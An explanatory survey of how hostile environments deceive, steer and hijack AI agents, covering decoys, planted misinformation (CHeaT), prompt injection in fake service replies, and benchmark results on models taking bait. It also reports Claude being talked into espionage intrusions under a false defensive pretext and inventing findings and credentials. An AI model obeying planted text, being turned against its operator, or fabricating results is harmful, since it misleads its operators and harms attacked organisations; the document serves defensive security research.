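# How hostile environments deceive, steer and hijack AI agents that explore them

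## Exploring agents and environments controlled by an opponent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads text about its situation, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a command line or a web browser, and reads the result before choosing again. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and permissions. The agent's environment is everything it observes and acts on, including hosts on a network, files, web pages and the output of its own tools.

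Agents often work in environments that belong to somebody else. The owner is usually indifferent to the agent but sometimes wants it to fail. A hostile owner has an unusual advantage, because an agent exploring an unfamiliar network learns about it only from the network's replies. The owner can use those replies to deceive the agent, waste its time, and in some cases take it over. Most measurements of how well this works come from computer security, where defenders set decoys and traps for AI agents that try to break in.

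### A scan and its reply

For example, an operator might give an agent one network address and ask it for a particular file on the machine there. The agent starts with a port scan, which tries the machine's numbered entry points and lists the ones that respond. It finds a file server and a website. It plans to try the file server first because some file servers allow access without a password, and this one does. The agent lists the files, downloads one that looks like a backup, and finds a username and password inside, so it now plans to try that password on the website's administration page.

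*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) divides each round of such a run into planning, execution and analysis of the response. The rounds continue until the agent reaches its goal or its limit on steps or time.

In that run, the operator wrote a sentence or two at the start. The machine's owner wrote nearly everything the model has read since, by deciding which ports answer, what greeting the file server prints, which files exist and what they contain. Pasquini and colleagues describe even an ordinary web request as a "communication medium" between the defender and the agent. The agent cannot close this channel and still do its job, because it has only the replies to plan with.

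An agent can also retain what it reads through the channel for a long time. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes two common designs for agents of this kind. In the simpler design, a single model reads the raw output and picks the next command. The larger design uses three models. The first summarises the output, the second adds the summary to a running record of hosts, ports and passwords and picks the next step, and the third writes the command. The three are normally copies of one model with different prompts and separate context windows (the limited text a model can read at one time). A false line in a downloaded file can pass through the summary into the record, where it no longer looks like something a stranger wrote. The problem is worse when the agent forgets where a conclusion came from. PentestGPT, an early agent, kept only its last five commands in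 its chat history, so it could keep a conclusion after losing the evidence for it.

Current agents sometimes identify decoys, so Ayzenshteyn and colleagues go too far in arguing that an agent treats everything it collects as valid, where a human might question inconsistencies. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source attack agent, ARTEX, against web applications containing decoys, and some of its reports labelled an item as a decoy. In five runs, though, ARTEX flagged one decoy and presented a different planted secret as genuine in the same report.

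### The altered environment

The formal picture is short. At round $t$ the agent $A$ takes its goal $g$ and the environment $e_t$ and picks an action $a_t$, which turns the environment into $e_{t+1}$:

$$A(g, e_t) \rightarrow a_t, \qquad e_t \xrightarrow{\;a_t\;} e_{t+1}$$

The opponent leaves $A$ and $g$ alone. It puts a function $M$ between the world and the agent, so that the agent chooses from an altered environment:

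$$A(g, M(e_t)) \rightarrow a'_t$$

The opponent tries to find an $M$ that makes $a'_t$ an action the opponent wants. In Pasquini and colleagues' version, $M$ is their tool Mantis, which plants instructions in the replies of fake services.

$M$ covers only the part of the environment that the opponent controls. At the start of a run, this is the target, not the agent's own computer or its operator's instructions. The defender in this model also does not know which language model the agent uses, what the agent's goal is, or what weaknesses the defender's own machine has (otherwise the defender would fix them).

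The agent also has a limit, however intelligent it is. If $M(e)$ and an honest environment return exactly the same replies, the agent will behave the same way in both, apart from randomness in the model's choices. To tell them apart, it needs a flaw in the fake, a reason to expect fakes, or an observation from somewhere the opponent does not control. Real decoys are far from perfect, so they often have detectable flaws.

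Ayzenshteyn and colleagues express the same idea in terms of data. Let $X$ be every string an agent could come across in the network, including file names, file contents, web addresses, service greetings, and configuration settings. The defender turns $X$ into $X'$ by adding text to existing strings or planting new ones, and every tool the agent uses to look around then returns some part of $X'$. Because real people use the same network, the defender may add a fake log but may not rename employees' files or break a working service. Much of the defender's work is finding changes that an agent will read and a legitimate user will never notice.

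Since the defender prepares $X'$ before the agent arrives, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues treat the contest as a Stackelberg game. In such a game one player, the leader, commits to a move and the other, the follower, responds to it. The leader picks the move that will turn out best once the follower has made its best response. If $r(X')$ is the agent's response and $u_D$ is the value of the outcome to the defender, the defender looks for

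$$\max_{X'} \; u_D\big(X', r(X')\big)$$

This differs from the textbook leader-follower game, in which the follower sees the leader's move. Here the agent sees the strings but doesn't know which ones the defender planted, and the defender's whole gain depends on that ignorance. The defender can also make more than one move. Mantis waits until a visitor has exploited one of its decoys, which is good evidence of bad intent, before inserting its text into the next reply.

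The two groups also define success for the defender differently, which affects any comparison of their numbers. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues count a success if the defender stops the agent, delays it, or obtains firm evidence that it is there. Pasquini and colleagues count one only if the agent misses its goal and the defender's own sabotage also works. A decoy that only raises an alarm therefore counts as a success only under the first definition.

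### Deceiving, steering and hijacking

An altered environment can deceive, steer or hijack an agent. A *deceived* agent holds a false belief, meaning that its notes or final report contain something untrue, such as a password that doesn't work. A *steered* agent's actual choices lead somewhere else, for instance to the file server instead of the website. A *hijacked* agent serves someone else's goal, as when an agent that came to steal a file ends up giving the machine's owner access to its operator's computer.

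A single trap can deceive, steer and hijack an agent, but the three don't always occur together. Roh and colleagues found that ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine on 30 of the 120 tasks that had decoys. On 20 of those 30, it had no working exploit, so its attack had failed regardless of the decoy, and the deception consisted of a false report to the agent's operator. Steering doesn't require falsehood, since a real but worthless server with plenty of real leads can keep an agent busy.

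An opponent can hijack an agent without planting instructions for it to obey, so an agent that never takes orders from strangers can still be hijacked. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted no instructions, but they led agents to run untrusted code on the attacker's side by using false logs and tempting leads to make running it look like a sensible next step.

### Decoys against human intruders

Most of these traps are older than language models. A decoy is any fake asset that a defender places for an intruder to find. A honeypot is a decoy system or service with no real use, so any contact with it is suspicious. A canary credential is a fake password or key that raises an alert when someone uses it; many security papers use the broader term honeytoken for such planted data. A tarpit is a service that keeps a visitor in a long, useless interaction. All of these traps add something false to a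 network, unlike hardening, which removes real weaknesses.

Prompt injection is a new kind of attack, since it has no effect on a human reader. Someone places text in data a model reads and words it so that the model follows it as an instruction. Pasquini and colleagues split an injection into the instruction itself and a trigger, a phrase that gets the model to treat the instruction as a command instead of as content. The injections that matter for exploring agents are indirect, meaning they come from a page, file or database the agent fetches rather than from its user. A counterattack is a trap, with or without prompt injection, that makes the agent expose or damage its operator's machine or accounts.

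AI developers also use the word "honeypot" for tests of their own models' conduct, which serve a different purpose. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* mentions one example, a Google DeepMind proposal to detect misaligned agents with honeypots.

In a famous early use of decoys in the 1980s, Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, created fake defence files to keep an intruder connected long enough for a trace. By the 2000s researchers were building more elaborate decoys, and Roh and colleagues highlight two that redirected attackers instead of blocking them. Shadow honeypots, from 2005, sent suspicious traffic to a closely monitored copy of the real service. Honey-patches, from 2014, fixed a known flaw and sent anyone who still tried to exploit it to a decoy full of false information.

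Companies have never been very enthusiastic about decoys. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, describes several waves of interest that faded, and notes that no major security framework, contract or insurance policy he has seen required the technique. He attributes this mostly to the attention decoys demanded. A Forrester analyst observed in 2018 that a decoy system was one more thing on the network for a company to manage, and a Gartner analyst advised buyers in 2019 to check how many hours the upkeep would take. In 2021 and 2022, larger firms bought four of the five specialist vendors that one industry writer had listed as the best.

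Fast AI attackers have revived interest in deception. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ran trials and saw "a compelling case" for using deception more, and in 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published its first detailed guide to decoys. The US Army wants decoys that make AI attackers use up tokens, the units of text that operators pay for, on unimportant parts of a network. Zeltser likes the technique but doubts that it will become mainstream this time.

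### Attacks that AI agents have carried out

A penetration-testing agent looks for weaknesses in computer systems and exploits them, with or without the owner's permission. Most of the evidence about hostile environments comes from these agents because their entire task is to explore an unknown system, and researchers have plenty of practice machines that an agent can safely break into. The outcome is also easy to check, since the agent either obtained the protected file or did not. Researchers can run the same agent with and without decoys and compare the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent reaches its real target.

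The other reason is that the attacks are real. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company, which makes Claude, detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had Claude attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

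One sequence in the report follows the loop closely. Claude scanned a target, listed its services and found a flaw that let outsiders make the server send requests for them. It wrote an exploit, tested it by watching for the server's responses, and wrote up the result. A human reviewed the findings and approved the attack. Claude then broke in and began to map the internal services. The sequence took Claude one to four hours and the human two to ten minutes.

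Those few minutes affect how far laboratory results carry over to real attacks. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues assume that no human steps in when an agent gets stuck, because constant rescue would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. GTG-1002's operators did not watch constantly, but they decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation and then to data theft, and they might have caught a decoy at those points. They also had reason to be wary of Claude, which Anthropic found often overstated its findings, sometimes made them up, and claimed to hold credentials that did not work. An operator who sees a password fail cannot easily tell whether a defender planted it or the model invented it.

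A year later, in July 2026, ARTEX appeared as open-source software, and by late August both criminals and spies were using it, according to Roh and colleagues. It coordinates a team of agents and works with any language model. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published that October, describes how a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up an attack that went through ConnectWise, an IT management software company, to reach its customers' Microsoft 365 systems. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) summarises the main findings. Microsoft considers the group aligned with the Chinese government. In several cases the group gained privileged access to an organisation less than three hours after first targeting it.

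Most of the targeting failed, however, and much of it was crude. Microsoft counted 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute and more than 111,000 failed attempts on October 11 alone, which would take less than forty minutes at that pace. Account lockouts made up nearly 98 percent of the activity. An intruder that makes so many attempts so quickly has many chances to hit a decoy, which is one reason to set them.

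Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that another group, the financially motivated Storm-3358, began using ARTEX against financial firms in October. By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) listed six groups, including Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that US agencies blame for the 2024 breaches of American telephone companies. The developer has withdrawn the source code, but Greig's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that other people had already copied it and that at least one Chinese company sells access to a version. Security researchers have begun to respond with honeypots, and David's *ARTEX Honeypots* (2026) describes seven aimed at ARTEX that the firm NebuSec published.

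These accounts come largely from companies describing what they saw on their own systems, and Anthropic could see only the part of the campaign it reported that ran through Claude. The accounts still establish that AI agents carry out real intrusions, but they do not show agents doing so without people. Anthropic describes people approving each major step, and Microsoft says that the groups used ARTEX to speed up work they already did.

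The same loop applies to agents that are not intruders. An agent that reads a web page to compare prices depends on the page's author as much as an attack agent depends on the owner of the host it scans, and criminals can set the same traps that defenders do. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents* reports six types of attack that use web content against visiting agents. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes a tool that runs Anthropic's coding agent inside automated software builds on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The tool could expose the project's secret keys when the agent processed untrusted material from the site. A criminal who supplies such material controls much less of the environment than a defender with a whole network does, but the agent already has access to its owner's keys.

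## How readily agents take bait

Defenders designed most decoys for human intruders, so a figure for how often AI agents take bait means little without a human figure to compare it with. In the Tularosa study, 138 professional red-teamers, people whom organisations pay to attack their own systems, tried to break into a live test network over two days. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact number of participants.

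The researchers separately varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told the red-teamers that it might. Some red-teamers faced decoys with a warning, some faced decoys without one, some were warned about decoys that weren't there, and a control group had neither decoys nor a warning. The false warning let the researchers separate the effect of decoys from the effect of believing in them.

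Ferguson-Walter (2022) reports in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* that decoys slowed and confused experienced red-teamers. In *Honeyquest*, Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024) review this work and note that decoys also worked on people who knew about them, and that even believing decoys might be present had an effect. Researchers had previously assumed that a decoy must be secret to be useful.

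### A questionnaire for attackers

A live exercise with 130 professionals is expensive to repeat, so Kahlhofer and colleagues replaced the network with a questionnaire that takes about an hour. Each of its 174 questions shows something an attacker might see while exploring, such as a file list, a web server's configuration file, or a record of web traffic. Participants can mark any line as something they would exploit or as a trap they would avoid, or leave it alone. Eighty questions show ordinary material, 23 contain a real risk, such as a badly outdated server, and 71 contain a planted trap, such as a file called keys.json.

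The 47 participants attacked the trap in 37 percent of their answers to questions that contained one, and identified it as a trap in 15 percent. In the rest, they marked only other lines or nothing. They found the real risk in 44 percent of answers to questions that had one. They also marked something to exploit in 44 percent of answers to the ordinary questions, so they marked lines fairly freely. Some said afterwards that they had thought it "better mark too much than too little".

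Some questions came in two versions, identical except for an added trap, which let the researchers test whether a trap draws attention away from a real weakness. They had 216 such pairs of answers. People marked the real weakness 87 times when there was no trap beside it and 68 times when there was:

$$\frac{68}{87} \approx 0.78$$

The trap cut the chance of finding the weakness by about 22 percent. In 28 pairs the person found the weakness only in the version without the trap, and in 9 pairs only in the version with it. Chance alone would rarely produce such a split (p = 0.0013). The evidence is still fairly thin, because the test covered five kinds of trap and only two of them, both fake lines in a web server's reply, had a significant effect on their own.

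### The same questions for 21 language models

In the 2026 preprint *Honeyquest for LLMs*, Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security vendor Horizon3.ai gave the same 174 questions to 21 language models from ten providers. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to small open models trained for security work. Together they made 10,962 decisions, which works out to three passes through the questionnaire per model. The company's white paper on the study, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), gives the main figures and urges companies to plant more decoys.

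| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Took a trap in a file listing | 42% | 82% |
| Took a trap in a server configuration file | 54% | 87% |
| Took a trap in a web server's response | 36% | 84% |
| Took a trap in web requests | 30% | 70% |
| Took a trap, all questions | 37% | 78.5% |
| Found the real risk | 44% | 77.6% |

The models took the bait about twice as often as people did, but they were also much better at finding real weaknesses. Every model fell for more traps than the average person. Kimi K2 Thinking had the lowest rate, at 61 percent, and four models, three of them versions of Claude, reached 92 percent.

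In *Hacking the Hackers*, newer Claude Opus and GPT models took fewer of the traps than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 took 92 percent, Opus 4.7 took 77 percent and Opus 4.8 took 73 percent, while GPT-5.4 took 82 percent and GPT-5.5 took 72 percent. The paper presents taking bait as a failing that greater capability doesn't fix. These figures make that less clear, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

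The 47 human participants in the comparison were 35 security professionals, most of whom build security products, and 12 players of hacking contests, most of them graduate students. The white paper incorrectly calls them red-teamers. Kahlhofer and colleagues, who recruited them, consider their skills close to those of real attackers, which may be right, but the participants didn't break into systems for a living.

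The figures for obvious bait also seem to contain a slip. Models attacked conspicuous passwords and keys 83 to 100 percent of the time, and the white paper gives 46 to 66 percent as the rate at which people *recognised* the same bait. In the original data, those are the rates at which people *attacked* it, with 46 percent for a file called passwords.txt and 66 percent for one called private-key.pem. Obvious bait therefore works quite well on people too, although they marked passwords.txt as a trap in 49 percent of answers.

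### Naming a trap and attacking it anyway

The most surprising result is that when a model wrote in its reasoning that it suspected a trap, it still attacked one 73.4 percent of the time and correctly avoided the trap only 20 percent of the time. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the preprint, describes a model that called passwords.txt an obvious honeypot and then continued its attack.

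Prinos and colleagues also checked whether recognition predicted avoidance, using a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The correlation was 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.73).

Claude Opus 4.8 had one of the clearest gaps between suspicion and action. It voiced suspicion of a trap in 98 percent of its reasoning but still attacked 73 percent of the traps. If both figures refer to the same set of questions, it did both in at least 71 percent of them (98 + 73 − 100). Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, attacked nearly as many traps (68 percent) but voiced suspicion only 10 percent of the time.

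However, Llama's figures also help explain why the correlation is so low. Llama avoided 32 percent of the traps but voiced suspicion on at most 10 percent of the questions, so it passed over at least 22 percent of the traps without showing any sign of noticing them. A model can avoid a trap because it recognizes it or because it finds the line uninteresting, and the avoidance score counts both. Suspicion could be helping stronger models while weak ones avoid just as many traps by overlooking them. The sample is also small. With 21 models, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.43 to be statistically significant.

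A correlation across models also doesn't show whether a given model becomes more careful once it suspects something. A better test is to compare the attack rate when models were suspicious, 73.4 percent, with the overall rate of 78.5 percent. Suspicion went with only slightly fewer attacks.

It also matters what the model was suspicious of. The three quotations that *Hacking the Hackers* attributes to named models are all poor examples of a model attacking a trap that it has recognised:

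- Kimi K2.5 described two lines as classic canaries and then attacked a different line, the planted trap, which it took to be genuine.
- Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a fake path-traversal flaw (a web address that seems to let visitors fetch files they shouldn't see) after writing that nothing there looked like deliberate bait. The trap had simply fooled it.
- Claude Opus 4.7 picked out an ancient version of the Apache web server, considered that it might be a honeypot, and judged it worth probing anyway. But Kahlhofer and colleagues had labelled that version of Apache as a real risk. Opus 4.7 may have attacked a planted line in the same question as well, but the quoted reasoning is about the right target.

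A better example is a fourth quotation, in which a model that the white paper doesn't name called a file an obvious honeypot and marked it for attack anyway. This resembles the passwords.txt case and suggests that the gap is real. However, the 73 percent figure probably overstates how often a model attacked the same line it had called a trap. Kimi, for instance, knew there were traps but was wrong about where they were.

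### What it costs to attack a trap

Even a model that suspects the right line may have good reason to attack it. Suppose the model thinks a line is a real weakness with probability $p$. A real weakness is worth $V$ to the attacker, and touching a trap costs $C$. Attacking is worthwhile when

$$pV > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{V+C}$$

If the penalty for setting off an alarm is four times the reward for a real find, the attacker should hold back unless the line is more than 80 percent likely to be real. If there is no penalty for touching a trap, the threshold falls to zero, and it makes sense to attack even an "obvious honeypot" on the small chance that it isn't one.

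The people who took the questionnaire had some reason to mark sparingly. In the tutorial, Kahlhofer and colleagues explained that attackers avoid traps so they don't waste time or set off alarms, and asked participants for their next move, "not an exhaustive list". Nobody scored the answers, but each extra mark took a little effort, and the median participant spent only 19 seconds on a question.

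The models worked from a single fixed prompt. According to hrbrmstr, its instructions were to mark the lines that looked worth attacking and the lines that looked like traps, so the models knew there might be traps. Neither hrbrmstr nor the white paper mentions a penalty for attacking a trap or a limit on the number of marks. An extra mark takes a language model almost no computation. If the prompt set no penalty or limit, the models' behaviour is close to optimal under the formula.

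The original study's scoring also raises both the trap rate and the risk-finding rate of anyone who marks many lines. Any attack mark on a trap counts as falling for it, and any attack mark on a real risk counts as finding it, so someone who attacked every line would fall for every trap and find every risk. This hardly affected the human results, since people marked every line in only 0.19 percent of their answers. But if Prinos and colleagues kept the same rule, a model would score higher than people on both measures simply by marking more lines, and the models did score much higher on both.

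People attacked something in the 80 ordinary questions 44 percent of the time, but *Hacking the Hackers* gives no equivalent figure for models. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the difference between 37 and 78.5 percent comes from gullibility and how much from the models marking more targets in general. The models were choosing to some extent, though, since they attacked only 70 percent of the traps in web requests, against 83 percent or more of the conspicuous passwords and keys.

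Some of the traps also can't be identified by reading. Kahlhofer and colleagues modelled several on real flaws, and told participants that whether a line was a weakness or a trap depended only on the actual software behind it. The fake path-traversal flaw that caught Opus 4.8 is one of these. An attacker looking for real flaws of that type has to try the fake ones too, so part of the models' score for taking bait comes from being good at finding real flaws.

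### From the questionnaire to live attacks

A questionnaire can show which bait is most tempting. Kahlhofer and colleagues used one to test three filenames from a field study by Nikiforakis and colleagues, who had left files on public file-hosting services and recorded which ones attackers tried to download. The three filenames ranked in the same order in both studies, which is encouraging, although three is a small sample.

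The questionnaire is much less informative about what an agent would do next. As hrbrmstr points out, each model answered in a single turn with no memory and no tools, and Prinos and colleagues call for tests with a full agent harness. A live agent that opens passwords.txt can try the passwords and, if they fail, reassess the whole machine. It also has to find the file first, whereas the questionnaire shows the model every line. A live agent's actions can also set off an alarm that ends the attack, which can't happen when a model fills in a questionnaire.

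Tracebit (2026), a company that sells decoys, ran ten models against a cloud account it controlled. In 95.9 percent of 951 runs, an agent touched a canary early enough to warn the defender before the attack succeeded. Whether an agent takes bait may depend on what else is available. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment that tests whether an agent takes decoys and canary credentials when it can also reach a real weakness.

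The questionnaire and the live tests gave conflicting results on the effect of warnings. The models in the questionnaire knew that there might be traps and attacked them anyway. hrbrmstr reports that when Tracebit repeated the Tularosa design with live agents, just telling them that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success, with a big drop for Claude Opus 4.7. Prinos and colleagues note the conflict but do not settle its cause.

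The results may differ partly because the two studies measured different things. Tracebit counted how often the attack succeeded, and an agent wary of everything may avoid real targets as well as fake ones. On a questionnaire, a wary model needn't miss real targets, because it can note its doubts and still mark the line. The content of the warning also matters. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that the attack agent Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when its prompt included specific clues, and in 19 percent without them.

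### Why the decoys did not protect the real target

In the human study, placing a trap beside a real weakness made people 22 percent less likely to find the weakness. For the models, *Hacking the Hackers* reports a 9.9 percent increase in that likelihood, which was not statistically significant. Horizon3.ai concludes that decoys can catch an AI attacker but can't be relied on to distract it, because an agent attacks the bait and the real target at the same time.

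The experiment doesn't test that explanation, because it didn't run any agents, in parallel or otherwise. Each model read one snapshot and could mark several lines in the same answer, so marking the bait didn't stop it from also marking the real weakness. People had limited time and patience, and the tutorial had asked them for their next move. It would be surprising if a trap had distracted models and people equally.

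A live agent's position is more like a human's, since it has limited steps, time or money. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) argues that whole decoy machines can use up a large part of an attacker's budget. An agent with fifty commands that uses thirty on a decoy has twenty left for the real target. The paper also notes that an agent, unlike a fixed attack script, can reconsider partway through and leave.

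Richer lures have distracted agents in live tests. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested seven models for two hours each in a cloud environment with real vulnerabilities. With ordinary canaries in place, the agents completed an average of 2.48 objectives per run, such as reading protected data or gaining higher privileges. When Tracebit added nine more kinds of deception, including false documents and fake attack paths, the average fell to 0.23.

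Tracebit has an obvious interest in that result, and it ran only about ten trials for each model and scenario. Still, the result suggests that AI attackers can be distracted. An agent can check a single fake line in a moment, but a false trail can keep it busy for most of its two hours.

The protection was uneven, however. OpenAI's Astra still reached at least one objective in 8 of its 10 runs against the full set of traps, and Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive. Horizon3.ai's point about parallel attacks also partly holds outside the questionnaire. An operator with enough money can run many copies of an agent at once, and a decoy that occupies one copy does not stop the others from finding the real target.

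## False evidence and simulated services

A fake password file usually delays an agent only briefly, because the agent tries the password, fails and moves on. A false statement about the network can do more damage, because the agent may copy it into its notes and plan around it for the rest of the run. CHeaT, a defence that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues built on this idea, plants false text in logs, file names, web pages and settings before an attacker arrives. In their full-scale test, which used models from 2024, no attack got past it.

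The result has not held up well. In 2026, agents ignored the same kinds of text or disproved it with one or two commands. Newer decoys therefore reply to the agent as it explores or move it to a copy of the real system.

### How a false fact gets in

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues began with seven weaknesses of language models, two of which can lead an agent to accept false facts. An agent has to rely on untrusted input, and its training biases it towards whatever appears often in tutorials, so it readily pursues a well-known flaw or an account called "admin".

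Limited memory and a tendency to follow one lead to the end before trying another also keep agents pursuing false leads. Irrelevant text can crowd useful findings out of an agent's memory. To test the second weakness, the researchers gave PentestGPT a file server with many ordinary folders and one that looked private, which held 250 folders, each inside the last. Over 20 trials, the agent consistently went to the deepest folder.

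The remaining three are faults a defender can trigger. Models sometimes invent things, especially when looking for a password that isn't there. Some unusual characters reach a model in a different form from what a person sees on screen. Safety training makes models refuse some requests, so planted text can set off a refusal.

The simplest technique in CHeaT uses the first of these weaknesses to give the agent a false belief. The defender adds a log entry about an update that supposedly fixed every known flaw. An agent reading the log for some other purpose summarises it, adds "fully patched" to its record of the machine, and drops the exploits it had planned to try. The entry worked even in places where it made no sense, such as the source of a web page, and the agent kept taking it into account in later steps. Sometimes a single sentence denying that the machine had any vulnerabilities was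 enough to make an agent report that it had found none.

A false version number can lead an agent to waste time on an exploit that can't work. For example, a fake settings file might list an old program with a notorious flaw such as Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in 2014 that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. Misleading logs can also form a trail. One log records an administrator's login from a certain address, and when the agent connects to that address, it finds another log that points to a different one. The trail slows the agent down but doesn't stop it, unless the last log points back to the machine with the first log and the agent goes round in a loop.

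CHeaT also hides true facts. Some control characters don't show up on a person's screen but change the text that a model receives, so a defender can put them next to a version number that people still read normally and the model loses. In a file name, they cause a different problem. A person can press a key to complete the name, but a model has to write it out and often gets it wrong. (The same difference can reveal that a visitor is a model.)

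CHeaT has 15 techniques, including ones that overload an agent's memory or lead it to run the defender's code. Eleven depend on misinformation and only one needs prompt injection, so an agent trained to ignore planted instructions would still be exposed to most of them.

### The evaluation of CHeaT

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues first tested what happens when an agent reads a single planted item. They wrote 249 pieces of false text and put each one in 17 kinds of place, such as a script, a login page or a list of scheduled jobs, for a total of 4,233 items. The agents tested were PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, each running on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Another language model judged the outcomes.

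The defence succeeded 55 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the model. With only the five best techniques in the five best places, it succeeded 76 to 87 percent of the time.

In these numbers, misinformation counted as a success once it entered the agent's notes, which is much weaker than stopping an attack. An agent could write down a false version number, test it, discard it and break in some other way, and the defender would still score a success. The paper's example for the false patch notice is stricter and requires the agent to stop.

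The researchers also estimated what happens when an agent meets several traps. If each trap works with probability $p$, and the traps work independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ traps works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For Llama, the model that resisted best, the estimate passed 95 percent after five traps. The estimate treats the traps as independent, which is a strong assumption, because a model that recognizes a fake patch notice will probably recognize a fake version number too.

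The second test used complete attacks, so its result doesn't depend on the weak definition of success. The targets were 11 practice machines (five easy, four medium and two hard) from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a computer to find a hidden piece of text. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, tried to gain full control of each machine three times without traps and three times with ten planted items.

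With the traps in place, PentestGPT never found a way in, which is why Ayzenshteyn and colleagues claim 100 percent protection. But PentestGPT wasn't a very strong attacker. Without traps, it exploited an entry point in 14 of 33 runs, and it never did so on four of the 11 machines. A drop from 14 to zero is still a large effect, but the 100 percent figure includes machines that were already safe from this agent.

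### Attackers that expect false text

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then gave the attacker some precautions. In this test PentestGPT, again running on GPT-4o, read a mixture of honest and planted text. The planted text reworded examples that the attacker had been able to study, so it should have been fairly easy to spot.

| Attacker's precaution | Planted text that still worked | Honest text wrongly rejected |
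|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | – |
| Relevant excerpts from the paper | 78% | 9% |
| Similar examples of traps | 74% | 8% |
| Simple text classifier | 70% | 6% |
| Larger trained classifier | 5% | 66% |
| Description of the traps in the agent's instructions | 1% | 94% |
| Automatically optimised warning | Under 1% | 99% |
| Further training on examples | 11% | 49% |
| Majority vote of the detectors | 14% | 25% |

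The precautions that worked best made the agent nearly useless, because an agent that rejects 94 percent of honest text has very little left to plan with. The majority vote best balanced resisting traps with accepting honest text, but Ayzenshteyn and colleagues point out that a 14 percent chance of failing at each trap becomes a 78 percent chance of failing at least once over ten traps, again assuming that the traps work independently.

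Part of the dilemma was specific to GPT-4o. Given the same excerpts from the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected only 8 percent of honest text, and 49 percent of the planted text worked on it, compared with 78 percent for GPT-4o. A live agent can also run a command to check an item, which is the most useful precaution, but the test scored only whether an agent accepted or avoided each item.

### What later agents did with the same traps

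Newer agents largely did check when Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, tested 13 traps covering all six of CHeaT's groups of techniques. The researchers planted all 13 in 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of practice copies of real applications with known flaws. The attacker was a newer version of PentestGPT, running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 or GLM-5.3. Each model had three tries at each application.

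Without any defence, the models broke in at least once in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application. Adding the 13 traps changed neither that total nor any individual model's total.

The agents' records show why the 13 traps failed. The agents ignored six because the text was unrelated to what they were testing at the time. They gave up on five more after one or two checks. For example, one trap advertised an account with a weak password, but the agent checked the machine's list of users and found no such account. The other two traps used disguised characters, which the agents decoded while continuing with an exploit that already worked.

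This is far from what the formula for combined traps predicts. If an agent met all 13 traps, and each independently stopped it 14 percent of the time (the rate CHeaT achieved against the majority vote), the traps would stop 86 percent of runs. Even with three tries per application, only about ten of the 29 break-ins would remain, but all 29 did.

Wang and colleagues were proposing a replacement for static traps, so they had some reason to find fault with the traps. They also tested 13 examples rather than 249, and adapted them to web pages. Because they counted only break-ins, a trap that raised an alarm without stopping the attack would have received no credit. Still, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had expected the weaknesses behind CHeaT to persist in future models, but within about two years planted text alone no longer stopped attacks by these models.

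### Services that a language model simulates

Planted text fails when an agent checks it and finds nothing behind it. A simulated service has an answer to the check.

Defenders have simulated services for decades. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between making a simulation convincing and keeping it safe and easy to run. A low-interaction honeypot sends canned replies. It is safe and takes little work to run, but it is easy to recognise. One team found more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet by looking for 20 patterns in their default replies. A high-interaction honeypot is usually a real machine. It convinces more visitors, but it takes more work to run, and an intruder might use it to attack other systems.

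Language models seem to let a honeypot imitate a machine without giving an intruder a real one to take over. When an agent asks for a list of files, the honeypot's software sends a model the request, a description of the pretend machine and the conversation so far. The model then writes a plausible list of files that don't exist.

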